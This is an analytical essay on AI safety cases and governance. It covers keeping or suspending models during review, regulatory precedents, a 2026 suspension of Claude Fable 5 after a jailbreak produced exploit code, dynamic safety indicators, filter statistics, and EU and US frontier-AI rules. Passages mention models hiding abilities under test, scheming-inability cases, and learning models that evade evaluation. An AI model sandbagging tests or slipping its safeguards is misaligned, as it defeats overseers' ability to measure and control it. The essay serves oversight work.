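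## Whether a model stays in use while new evidence is reviewed

Reviewing a safety case again can take weeks, and people keep using the model during that time unless someone stops them. The developer, or a regulator with the power to intervene, can let use continue, limit it, or stop it until the review ends. Limits might mean a stricter filter, fewer users, or no access to tools that run code.

This choice also determines who has the burden of proof. If use continues, people who think the model is dangerous have to prove it before anything changes, whereas if use stops, the developer has to prove the model is safe before customers get it back. If use is limited, the two sides share the burden, because critics need enough evidence to justify the limits and the developer has to show that the limits cover the danger. Neither side can prove much early in a review, so the side with the burden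 usually loses for the first few weeks.

An example with invented numbers shows when it makes sense to keep a model in use, limit it or stop it. Someone reports a flaw in the model's safeguards. If the report is right, the flaw will cause $50 million of harm a week. Stopping the model would cost its users $8 million a week. Limiting its use would cost them $2 million a week and prevent four-fifths of the harm.

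| Chance that the report is right | Expected weekly cost if use continues | With limits | If use stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1 million | $2.2 million | $8 million |
| 10% | $5 million | $3 million | $8 million |
| 90% | $45 million | $11 million | $8 million |

Limits have the smallest expected loss when the chance is between 5 and 60 percent, which probably covers most reports in their first days. But if the possible harm were a hundred times larger, stopping would have the smallest expected loss once the chance passed 0.6 percent. A weak report can therefore justify a complete stop if it is about help with biological weapons, but not if it is about spam. Reviewers won't have numbers like these, but they can usually tell which kind of harm a report involves.

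### Suspending a drug or a pesticide

American law normally lets a drug stay on sale while its maker contests its withdrawal. The FDA must notify the company and offer a hearing before it withdraws an approval, according to the federal regulation *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application* (eCFR). If there is an "imminent hazard to the public health", the Secretary of Health and Human Services may suspend the approval immediately and hold an expedited hearing afterwards, under the drug statute as it appears in the Social Security Administration's *P.L. 75–717* (1938). The secretary, a cabinet member, can't delegate this power.

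In August 1972 the FDA withdrew its approval of feed mixes containing DES, a hormone that farmers fed to cattle, and refused the makers a hearing. It wanted to act as quickly as it could in an emergency, but it did not claim that there was one. It let the makers sell their stocks until December because it saw no evidence of a public health hazard, according to OpenJurist's *Hess Clark Division of Rhodia Inc v. Food & Drug Administration*. If the mixes were safe enough to sell for four more months, the FDA probably had time for a hearing.

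An appeals court ruled against the agency. According to ELR's *Hess & Clark, Div. of Rhodia, Inc. v. Food & Drug Admin*, the court found that the FDA had detected residues of the hormone but hadn't adequately investigated what they meant for safety, or weighed the possible risks against the benefits for meat production. The law let the FDA withdraw the drug if new evidence left its safety unproven. The agency therefore had to produce evidence that raised a real doubt before the makers had to answer it.

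Pesticide law has a more detailed timetable. To cancel a pesticide's registration, EPA may have to go through a long hearing. U.S. Code's *Administrative review; suspension* lets it suspend the pesticide in the meantime if this is necessary to prevent an imminent hazard. The U.S. Code (2008) defines such a hazard by the length of the process: continued use during the time that cancellation takes would be likely to do unreasonable harm. The same chemical might therefore justify suspension if the hearing will last two years but not if it will last three weeks. An ordinary suspension works like this:

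1. EPA notifies the company of its findings about the hazard. It must also give notice that it intends to cancel the registration or change its classification.
2. The company has five days to ask for a hearing. If it doesn't, EPA can suspend the pesticide and no court can review the order.
3. The hearing starts within five days of the request, unless both sides agree to a later date.
4. After the evidence ends, the presiding officer has ten days to recommend an outcome, and the head of EPA has seven more to decide.

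If presenting the evidence takes a week, the pesticide can stay on sale for 34 days after the notice. When that is too long, EPA can declare an emergency and suspend the pesticide before the hearing. The emergency order stays in force during the hearing, but it expires unless EPA starts the cancellation process within 90 days. eCFR's *General Rules of Practice for Expedited Hearings* divides the burden of proof much as the court did for DES. Whoever wants the suspension presents a case for it, and the pesticide's defenders then have to persuade the agency.

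In October 1986, EPA used its emergency power against dinoseb, a weedkiller in some 300 products, after new information suggested that it could cause birth defects in the children of women exposed to it and sterility in men. The Justice Department's *Brief for the Federal Respondent in Opposition* reports that four companies asked for a hearing but withdrew their requests within two weeks. Six months after the order, fruit and vegetable growers in the Pacific Northwest sued, saying they had no workable alternative. A judge let them use dinoseb under restrictive conditions. An appeals court reversed part of that ruling but agreed that EPA should have investigated local economic effects, even though they looked minor nationally.

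The growers had a real grievance, since a national average can hide large losses for a few people. But they were the ones who benefited from the chemical, while the people who handled it faced much of the danger, and farmworkers joined the case on the other side. Similarly, when a developer says that customers depend on a model, a reviewer should ask whether those customers would also suffer the harm.

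### Changing a licensed nuclear plant

American nuclear law favors plants that are already running. A backfit is a change that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires at a plant because of a new rule or a new interpretation of an old one. Under eCFR's *Backfitting*, before requiring one, the NRC must show in a documented analysis that the change would bring a "substantial increase" in overall protection, and that this increase justifies the cost. The analysis covers the cost of downtime and any danger from added complexity. While the analysis is under way, the NRC can't delay the plant's other licensing decisions.

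Suppose the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wants a plant to add a $30 million backup pump. If the pump would make a safe plant slightly safer, the operator can object to the cost. But if the plant needs the pump to give the public "adequate protection", the NRC must require it whatever it costs. In an emergency, the NRC may act first and document its reasons later. The operator can usually choose another way to reach the same level of safety. The NRC can also skip the cost analysis when a plant is violating its license or when it is redefining what counts as adequate protection.

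NRC guidance defends the rule as a source of discipline and predictability. Without it, each new group of officials could require another expensive improvement, and an operator would never know whether it had finished. Frequent changes can also introduce new faults. Developers of AI models could make both arguments against constant demands for new filters.

However, the backfit rule protects nuclear plants that passed an outside review before starting up, and their regulator has decades of decisions about what adequate protection means. A frontier model usually starts with its developer's own approval, and AI has no comparable standard. Applying the rule to AI today would give a developer's judgment about its own product the status of a license. The rule would make more sense for a developer whose safety case had already withstood a challenge from an outsider with the power to reject it.

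### When a court finds a fault but leaves the decision in force

Judges face the same choice when they find a mistake in a decision that people already rely on. *Allied-Signal v. NRC*, a 1993 case in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. (the D.C. Circuit), concerned the annual fees that the NRC charges the organizations it licenses. The NRC had exempted nonprofit educational institutions, partly because they couldn't pass the fees on to customers, but it hadn't exempted other enterprises. According to an NRC document on the revised fees, the court sent that part of the fee rule back to the agency but left the rule in force while the agency reconsidered it.

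*Remand Without Vacatur in a Changing Environment* quotes the two-part test from the ruling. A court considers how serious the agency's fault is, and so how much doubt there is that the agency chose correctly. It also considers the disruption from "an interim change that may itself be changed". The second part makes sense for fees, because if the agency is likely to reach the same result with a better explanation, cancelling the fees means paying refunds and then perhaps collecting the money again.

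The *Allied-Signal* test has no separate factor for the harm that a faulty decision can do while it stays in force. A developer can't undo a cyberattack the way an agency can refund a fee. A safety case therefore needs this harm as a third consideration, though judges sometimes count it as a form of disruption. In *U.S. Sugar v. EPA*, industry and environmental groups both supported EPA's request to keep its standards for large boilers while it corrected them. Cancelling the standards would have removed limits on pollution.

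In 2017, a judge in the dispute over the Dakota Access oil pipeline found three errors in the government's environmental assessment but didn't consider them fundamental or impossible to correct, according to the ruling published by the National Indian Law Library (2017). The approval remained in force. By 2021, the D.C. Circuit had upheld a later order cancelling the pipeline's easement, its permission to cross federally regulated waters, but had reversed an order to stop the oil, so the oil could keep flowing without the easement, as *D.C. Circuit Upholds Vacatur and Remand of Dakota Access Pipeline Easement* explains. An AI company could end up in the same position by withdrawing its approval of a safety case while keeping the model in use.

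The NRC once tried to put the burden of proof on the people who had found a fault in its environmental review of a uranium mine. It acknowledged that the review had a significant gap, but kept the mine's license in force because the Oglala Sioux Tribe hadn't shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The D.C. Circuit (2018) held that this violated the National Environmental Policy Act, because the agency's duty to do a proper review didn't depend on whether an opponent could prove harm. Proving harm was particularly difficult for the tribe because the evidence would have come from the missing study.

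Some critics think courts leave faulty decisions in force too readily. *Remand Without Reversal* (Wu and Williams, 2000) argues that the practice invites officials to justify a decision after the fact. One opinion in *Honeywell International Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Cetient) points out that an agency has no incentive to hurry when its decision stays in force indefinitely, and recommends a time limit. Both criticisms apply to a developer that keeps selling a model while it repairs the safety case. The developer earns money each week the review lasts, and its staff know which conclusion would let sales continue. Requiring the model to go offline if the review isn't complete by a set date would correct the incentive to delay, but it would strengthen the incentive to reach that conclusion.

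### Reliance and how to reduce it

Customers plan around a decision to deploy a model, so they need to know that it will last. A hospital that uses a model to summarize patients' records can't replace it immediately, and a security team may be using it to find faults before criminals do. If any report of a jailbreak could stop a model, competitors would have an easy way to harm each other, and researchers might hesitate to report small problems. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying users within days because so many customers had complained.

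The arguments for keeping a model in use during a review get stronger the longer it has been in use. Few customers can have rebuilt their business around a model by its third day, so a short suspension then would be less disruptive than one two years later. The developer also knows the least about the model in those early days, which is a further reason to suspend it.

A developer can also make suspension easier by keeping a working alternative ready. OpenAI had one in spring 2025. On April 25 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, including when they were angry or acting impulsively. Users noticed almost at once. Late on April 27 OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI took both steps without waiting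 for proof that the flattery had hurt anyone.

OpenAI explained a few days later that its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery in its launch process and released the update anyway. It later promised to treat behavior problems as possible reasons to block a launch. Its decision to reverse the update was fast and sensible. It was also easy, because the old version was familiar and still worked, and customers lost almost nothing by returning to it. A developer has a much harder choice when the dangerous ability is the reason people bought the new model. The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in autumn 2026 didn't involve this choice, because they mainly affected training and unreleased models.

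### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small number of trusted partners, for defensive work.

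Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report and sent Anthropic a directive at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. The directive used export controls, which restrict what foreigners may receive, to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

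Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. The government approved Mythos 5's return to some American organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1, nineteen days after the directive.

Anthropic argued from the start that the finding was narrow. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives its reasons:

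- Weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities.
- Every model it tested could write the same demonstration, even Haiku 4.5, a much smaller one.
- Its filters deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. The technique got past the filters only within that margin, for routine defensive work.

The comparison with weaker models is the best of these arguments. An attacker gains little from tricking Fable 5 into doing what an older model does when simply asked, and anyone with the Amazon report could check the comparison. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and on June 12 nobody outside the company could be sure that the same method wouldn't produce something more harmful. Because the underlying model was so capable, even a small chance of that could justify suspending it for a few days, particularly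 since it had been public for only three.

The way the government did it is harder to defend. A restriction based on nationality doesn't match the danger, since an American criminal could have used the same technique. It also made narrower limits impractical. Anthropic might otherwise have kept the model available for other work by sending every request involving code to Opus 4.8 for two weeks, though this would have annoyed programmers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that developers may now need controls to establish who their users are. Those controls would make such an order easier to follow, but they wouldn't make it better suited to a faulty safeguard.

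Pesticide law would have required findings and offered a hearing within days, even after an emergency order. That process might not have been quicker, because its timetable allows 27 days plus the time for evidence. Anthropic's main disadvantage was that it couldn't properly answer an objection the government hadn't explained.

The review led Anthropic to train a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong and the finding was minor, the new filter would probably fail the backfit test, because it adds little protection and hinders every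 programmer who uses the model. That burden would matter much less if the government had evidence of a more serious danger.

Anthropic also accepted wider obligations. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* lists searching for its own security flaws, coordinating future launches with the government and reporting malicious use. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a "fragile truce". These obligations have little to do with the technique that started the dispute. A company whose product is offline has a strong reason to agree to unrelated conditions. This is another reason to make the authorities state in advance what would end a suspension.

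Anthropic has since proposed a system for scoring jailbreaks, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others helping to draft it. Reviewers would ask how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. The Amazon finding would score low on at least the first question. A shared scale could help a developer and a regulator decide within hours whether to limit a model's use or stop it entirely. But Anthropic promises immediate action on the most serious jailbreaks only "upon confirmation of severity", and its example is one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. This leaves the burden of proof on critics when delay would do the most damage.

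### Published weights

Nobody could have suspended Fable 5 if Anthropic had published its weights, because people who download weights run the model on their own computers, where they can remove its safeguards and ignore any request to stop. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published the weights of WizardLM-2, then took them down because they had forgotten to test the model for toxic output. By then others had copied the weights and posted them elsewhere.

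A government could ban companies from using a published model, and most large companies would probably obey. But a ban wouldn't stop someone who already had the file and wanted to use it for a crime.

So a developer needs stronger evidence before publishing a model, because it cannot suspend the model afterward. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a serious flaw causes the same harm every week until people stop using the model. The developer finds the flaw after four weeks and can withdraw a hosted model immediately, but people keep using the published version for two years. The flaw then does 26 times as much harm in the published version. If a 10 percent chance of such a flaw was acceptable for the hosted model, the chance for the published one would have to be below 0.4 percent to keep the expected harm the same.

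Testers would also have to study a version of the model that the developer has retrained as an attacker would, because refusal rates and filters are weak evidence about a model that users can retrain. OpenAI did this before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained a version to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking, and found that it still did worse than o3, a model the company already offered. This is much better evidence than a refusal rate, although it covers only the training methods OpenAI knew about at the time, and attackers can use later ones.

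Comparing a model with what is already available can also favor publishing its weights. If people can already download an equally capable model, one more set of weights adds little danger, and users get a model that no company or government can switch off. Customers outside the United States who lost Fable 5 overnight have good reason to value that. The comparison doesn't support publishing a model that is more capable than anything people can already download. The developer of such a model could host it for six months before publishing and let outside testers retrain it during that time, so that most of the serious findings arrive while the developer can still decide not to publish the weights.

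## How a safety case can be kept up to date

A premise of a safety case can fail the day after a review, and a developer that waits six months for the next review will rely on a faulty argument until then. Frequent checks help only if staff know which facts to check and which parts of the argument depend on them. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system that builds those checks into the safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this system as linking each claim to the current state of the AI and partly automating revision. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated it on a safety case about hacking.

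### Indicators attached to claims

The system combines checkable safety arguments with safety performance indicators. A checkable safety argument is written so that software can test whether its parts still match the system they describe. A safety performance indicator is a measurement attached to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses a set threshold, the claim is in doubt. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that the indicators come from UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, which requires them as a link between the safety case and what happens in operation.

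A number that a company tracks is a safety performance indicator only if a claim in the safety case depends on it, and most don't qualify. For example, passengers like a self-driving taxi that corners smoothly, but smoothness may have little to do with crashes. According to *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), an indicator can also be attached to an assumption, a piece of evidence or a safeguard.

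In the earlier hacking example, the model solved 11 of 50 challenges and human apprentices solved 20. With more invented numbers, a developer could keep that case up to date like this:

1. Staff store the argument in a form that software can read, and label each test result with its date, the model version and the tools the testers used. When the developer releases a new version, the software marks the old results as out of date.
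2. They choose an indicator for the claim that the model can't bring a novice up to apprentice level. Every two weeks, testers count how many of the 50 challenges the model solves with the best scaffolding available.
3. They set the thresholds in advance. The claim fails at 20, so they set an alert at 16 to leave time to act.
4. When the score reaches 16, the software sends an alert that lists every claim resting on this one, up to the main claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
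5. A named manager has one day to restrict the model's use for hacking tasks, unless a retest shows that the score was wrong, and one week to send reviewers a revised case.

Developers often leave the last two steps vague. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a warning does little good unless it reaches a person or automatic mechanism with the power to respond. Under Google DeepMind's framework, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". Stelling and colleagues praised the company for having such a process but wanted more detail on what would make an update necessary. A threshold set in advance would supply that detail.

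The vehicle standard doesn't help a developer choose the threshold. UL, its publisher, says the standard sets no pass/fail criteria or acceptable levels of risk. A developer could therefore adopt the whole method and still set the alert at 19, which would leave almost no time to act.

### Seven days to take a model offline

Nobody can test a model for kinds of cyberattack that don't exist yet, so the hacking template by Goemans and colleagues relies on watching for them after release. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, expand that part of the template with hypothetical deadlines. Their developer claims that it can detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days:

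- Monitoring detects the attack within one day.
- Staff update the safety case within five days of detection.
- The developer takes the model offline within one day of the main claim becoming false.

These deadlines add up to seven days only if each step starts as soon as the last one ends. Barrett and colleagues state this as a separate claim so that a reviewer can challenge it. They also give two examples of defeaters. Earlier attacks may have gone undetected for many weeks, and managers may give in to the pressure against shutdowns that Goemans and colleagues noted. One remedy Barrett and colleagues mention is to have an independent authority oversee the shutdown.

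The seven-day limit depends on another claim, that no novel attack has caused more than $1 billion of damage in the week after its detection. That is weak evidence about attackers who have a more capable model than anyone had before. The order of the steps is also doubtful, because the model stays in use while staff spend up to five days updating the case. OpenAI's guidelines for training runs put the pause first, and a developer could similarly limit the model's use on the day it detects the attack.

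### After an update

Developers also change their own models. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and related methods, and found that at most 10 percent linked claims to monitoring in operation and to decisions about what to do. They offer several reusable templates, including one for a system that keeps changing. Its main claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe" after a particular update, and it needs four kinds of support:

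- The developer followed a formal procedure for making changes and can reverse the update.
- Tests found no statistically significant decline from the previous version or another comparable system.
- The safety performance indicators are within limits set in advance.
- Records show that someone checked and approved the revised case.

Comparing each update only with the previous version can hide a slow decline. Suppose a model refuses 99 percent of dangerous requests, and each of ten updates lowers that rate by half a percentage point. A test of 200 requests would be unlikely to detect any one of those declines, but after the tenth update the model refuses only 94 percent. The developer should also compare each update with the version in the original safety case.

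Lee and colleagues tried a different template, for systems whose answers nobody can mark as right or wrong. In a government pilot, GPT-4o replaced one of the two people who score bids for contracts. On 200 synthetic bids, the person and the model were inconsistent 2.8 percent of the time, compared with 3.0 percent for two people. If those figures are shares of the 200 bids, the difference is less than half a bid, so the trial shows at most that the model was not much worse. The trial compared the two arrangements at only one point in time, so it provides no evidence about keeping a case current through a series of updates.

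### When new tests undermine a claim

Deciding whether new test results still support a claim takes some arithmetic. In an example with invented numbers, a developer claims that a filter lets through at most 1 percent of attempts to get help with a biological weapon. Testers make 300 attempts, and the filter stops them all.

The filter's true failure rate could still be above zero. If it were 1 percent, each attempt would have a 99 percent chance of being stopped, and the chance of stopping 300 in a row would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 4.9 percent. A higher failure rate would make the result even less likely. Statisticians therefore say that the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 percent, which just supports the claim. (When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same answer.)

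The testers then make 200 more attempts, and two get through. The filter has now failed in 2 of 500 attempts, or 0.4 percent. This is well below the limit, but the upper bound has risen to about 1.3 percent, because a filter that fails 1.3 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of letting through two or fewer attempts in 500. The tests no longer support the claim, although they don't show that it is false. If only one attempt had got through, the bound would have stayed just under 1 percent.

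| Tests counted | Failures | 95% upper bound | Is the 1% claim supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 300 | 0 | 1.0% | Yes, barely |
| All 500 | 2 | 1.3% | No |
| New 200 only | 2 | 3.1% | No |

Combining the two sets of tests makes sense only if they measure the same thing. If the testers used a new jailbreak in the last 200 attempts, the first 300 are irrelevant to how well the filter stops it. The bound for the new method is about 3.1 percent, and including the old tests makes the filter look better than it is.

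The reason for the two failures can matter more than their number. If the developer makes another 128 attempts and none gets through, the bound for all 628 tests falls back to 1 percent. That bound applies only to the mix of attempts the testers chose. If both failures came from the same trick, such as switching languages halfway through a request, an attacker who learns the trick can use it every time, and the filter might then fail on nearly every attempt. In that case the trick is a defeater, and more tests without it do not resolve the problem.

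The developer should also decide in advance how many more tests to run. If it recalculates the bound after each batch and stops as soon as the bound drops below 1 percent, a bad filter gets extra chances to pass by luck.

### How doubt reaches the main claim

In Barrett and colleagues' method, an unresolved defeater leaves a claim "unsupported", along with every claim that depends on it. If the filter claim loses its support, so does the claim that safeguards prevent biological misuse, and so does the main claim that the model is safe to deploy. These claims regain support when someone refutes the doubt, fixes the problem, or assesses the remaining risk and accepts it. A widely used model will nearly always have some open doubt, so managers may get into the habit of accepting the remaining risk just to clear doubts.

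Barrett and colleagues also tried to express confidence as a number. They gave each of the seven parts of the seven-day argument an illustrative probability between 60 and 90 percent. Multiplying these gives only 17 percent confidence that the developer would meet the deadline. A more cautious method adds up the doubt about each part, and because the total is 150 percent, it gives no assurance. To reach 95 percent confidence, each part would need a probability of about 99.3 percent, and the seven-day argument is only a small fragment of one safety case.

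Multiplication is correct only if the parts are independent. The same people and budget may be behind detecting an attack, updating the case and shutting down the model. Take three claims, each with a 90 percent chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance that all three are true is about 73 percent. If all three depend on whether the same team is on duty, they may succeed or fail together, and the chance could be as high as 90 percent. If the team can do one job on time only by neglecting another, it could be as low as 70 percent. Adding up the doubts gives that minimum of 70 percent however the claims are related. (Barrett and colleagues say that this method also assumes independence, but it doesn't.)

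Backup safeguards, like the executives who can each veto a training run, may all miss the same things. If two filters each miss 10 percent of attacks, and their misses are independent, only 1 percent of attacks will get past both. But filters trained on the same examples could miss the same attacks and let through the full 10 percent.

Shared assumptions can also affect the probability estimates themselves. Barrett and colleagues asked 50 copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, how likely various defeaters were to hold, and the average answers varied little when they repeated the exercise. The method is reproducible, as they say, but copies of one model have the same blind spots, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 independent experts.

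Requiring a confidence score would also encourage people to leave claims out of a safety case. Under either method, every uncertain claim lowers the total, so a careful argument with 40 steps can score lower than a careless one with ten. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, 13 of whom viewed such numbers negatively and one positively.

The calculations are more useful for deciding what to investigate than for deciding whether to release the model. In the seven-day example, resolving the doubt about detection would raise confidence from 17 to 25 percent, while resolving the doubt about shutdown would raise it only to 20 percent. Staff with time for only one investigation should probably choose detection. That choice still depends on the invented probabilities, but much less than a decision to release the model would.

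### What indicators miss

Staff can set indicators only for dangers they have thought of. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. It rested on the theory that a model would need both great skill at stealth and awareness of its own situation to do so. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) challenges that theory with the example of an accident. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth. Indicators for stealth and awareness would give no warning of a model that did similar damage through a single bad change.

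The same review recommends that the safety case explain what observed behavior would make it invalid. This is particularly important because developers want some of the abilities that would undermine the case. DeepMind, for example, may be working to improve its models' understanding of their situation, because this often makes a model a better product.

Developers can use general monitoring to look for dangers they haven't predicted, but then they need to know how well the monitoring works. Barrett and colleagues note that to accept a remaining doubt about the monitoring, someone has to estimate the harm from attacks it might miss, but nobody can describe those attacks in advance. They suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, so that society or the system can withstand unforeseen attacks.

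Evidence can also arrive faster than people can read it. Lee and colleagues list this among the limits of dynamic safety cases, along with the difficulty of updating arguments automatically and the lack of common standards. Even a modest monitoring system could produce many false alarms. If a developer checks 40 indicators every day and each check has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, staff will have to investigate about 12 false alarms a month. Language models can draft parts of a revised case, but Lee and colleagues say that people still need to check the accuracy and the evidence. One round of reviewing DeepMind's case took about four person-months, with six people each working roughly one day a week for three months.

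A model that behaves differently under test can make an indicator misleading. The reviewers noted that DeepMind had not shown that Gemini was performing as well as it could on the tests. If a model hides an ability, repeating the same tests every two weeks will produce consistently low, reassuring scores. Measurements from real use can help because the model is less likely to behave as though it is being tested. They are harder to interpret, though, since nobody knows how many harmful requests went unnoticed.

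### Models that learn while people use them

Test results for a model usually apply until the developer changes it, because its weights stay fixed while people use it. Remembering a user's name or looking something up in a document doesn't change the weights, since the model is only retrieving information. Under continual learning, the weights would change as the model worked, so it would gradually become a different model from the one that was tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how this could happen to an imaginary coding assistant.

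The assistant passes its safety tests and then learns from its users. Some are security researchers with good reasons to discuss software flaws, and the assistant becomes better at exploiting those flaws. Others object when it refuses a request, and most of them have legitimate purposes, so it learns to refuse less often. It may also learn to recognize tests and behave more cautiously during them. Its original test results no longer apply to it, even though nobody has attacked it or decided to make it less safe. In the filter example, combining tests from January and June would then mean combining results from two different systems.

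One proposed remedy is a drift bound, a safety performance indicator for the whole model that limits how far it may move from its tested state before the developer has to test it again. Choosing what to measure is difficult because a small change to the weights can remove a model's refusals, while a much larger one may be harmless. Developers could also log what the model learns, or try to separate the parts that learn from the parts that make it behave safely. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote in January 2026 that none of these methods was fully developed and that continual learning had not yet reached frontier models at scale.

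Testing a model more often while it is still learning can teach it how to pass the tests. A developer could avoid this by testing a copy with learning switched off. The developer could also keep the last copy that passed and return users to it whenever a newer one failed.

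## What AI laws and codes require before release and afterwards

Until recently, no law required an AI developer to write anything resembling a safety case or to keep one current. The European Union now regulates the most capable general-purpose models, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. All four require a written account of a model's risks by the time it is released. Only the European rules require the developer to assess those risks again if its reasons for accepting them no longer hold.

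| | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Due by release | Full risk assessment and a Model Report | Published report that summarizes risk assessments | As in California | As in California |
| What triggers an update | Loss of the justification for accepting the risk; for the most capable models, also the passing of six months | Release of a substantially modified model | As in California | As in California |
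| Deadline for the update | A reasonable time, or before release if the developer changed the model | Release of the modified model | As in California | As in California |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 |
| Who receives the documents | The EU's AI Office | The public; the state's Office of Emergency Services | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | The public; the emergency management agency and the attorney general |
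| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |
| In force | August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |

### Europe's Model Report

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. Their developers must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns these broad duties into detailed steps. The Code is voluntary, but developers that don't follow it must show in some other way that they comply with the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu,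 *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

A developer that signs the Code must carry out a full risk assessment before placing a model on the market, and may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. It then explains itself to the AI Office in a Model Report, which must include:

- a detailed justification for accepting the risks, with the safety margins the developer allowed;
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
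- an account of how the developer decided to go ahead, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision;
- the results of the relevant tests, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each.

This is close to a safety case with its defeaters listed in advance. Random samples make it harder for a developer to show only its most flattering results. The developer must also track its key risk decisions and be able to document them if the AI Office asks. A regulator could use those records to check whether executives had decided before they saw the assessment.

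The Code therefore requires developers to assess a model while they should still be deciding whether to release it. It can't ensure that they haven't already decided, and it doesn't require them to get the AI Office's approval before release.

The Code is weaker on the period before release. Its rule against proceeding with unacceptable risks covers development as well as sale, but the full assessment is due only before the model goes on the market. Until then, the developer can rely on lighter tests at points it chooses, such as after a certain amount of computing has been used. A model can therefore do harm during training or testing, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, before its developer has to give the AI Office a Model Report.

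The Model Report can also be up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. A developer that releases a model on March 1, 2027, for example, must send an interim report without delay, containing its justification and any information about wider changes in risk. The test results and outside evaluators' reports can follow by March 22. Only the report can be late, since the developer must already have done the assessment. But for three weeks the AI Office may have the developer's conclusion without the evidence needed to check it.

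### When the Code requires a second look

A signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification "has been materially undermined". Samwald and colleagues give several examples. One of the conditions the developer listed in its report may have come true, or the model's abilities, behavior or uses may have changed materially. A serious incident or near miss may have involved this model or a similar one. Researchers may have developed much better tests or found that the original assessment was materially inaccurate. As in the show-horse case, *Lyng*, the test is whether the decision has lost something it rested on, so an update can be required before anyone is hurt.

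This duty requires the developer to reopen the decision, not just edit the document. The developer must repeat the full risk assessment and, if the risks are no longer acceptable, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.

The Code would probably cover all four hypothetical findings described earlier: the stronger jailbreak, the test score corrected after a server fault, the escape of a rival's agent, and the dangerous knowledge restored to a published model. In the last case, though, the developer can't recall copies already downloaded. The Code suggests withholding a model's weights at first as one possible safeguard.

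The Code is much less strict about when an update must be finished than about what triggers one. The developer should finish an update within a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem, and must give it to the AI Office within five business days of approving it internally. If the reassessment takes two months, the AI Office might not hear of the problem until then, unless someone reports a serious incident. The Code also doesn't make clear whether customers can keep using the model in the meantime. But if the developer makes the change itself, for instance by giving the model new tools, it must complete the new assessment and report before releasing the change.

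For its most capable models on the market, the developer must also give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update in any of three situations:

- The model's capabilities, propensities (how it tends to behave) and affordances (such as the tools it can use) haven't changed since the last report.
- The developer will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
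- The model counts as at least as safe as a reference model that meets the Code's criteria.

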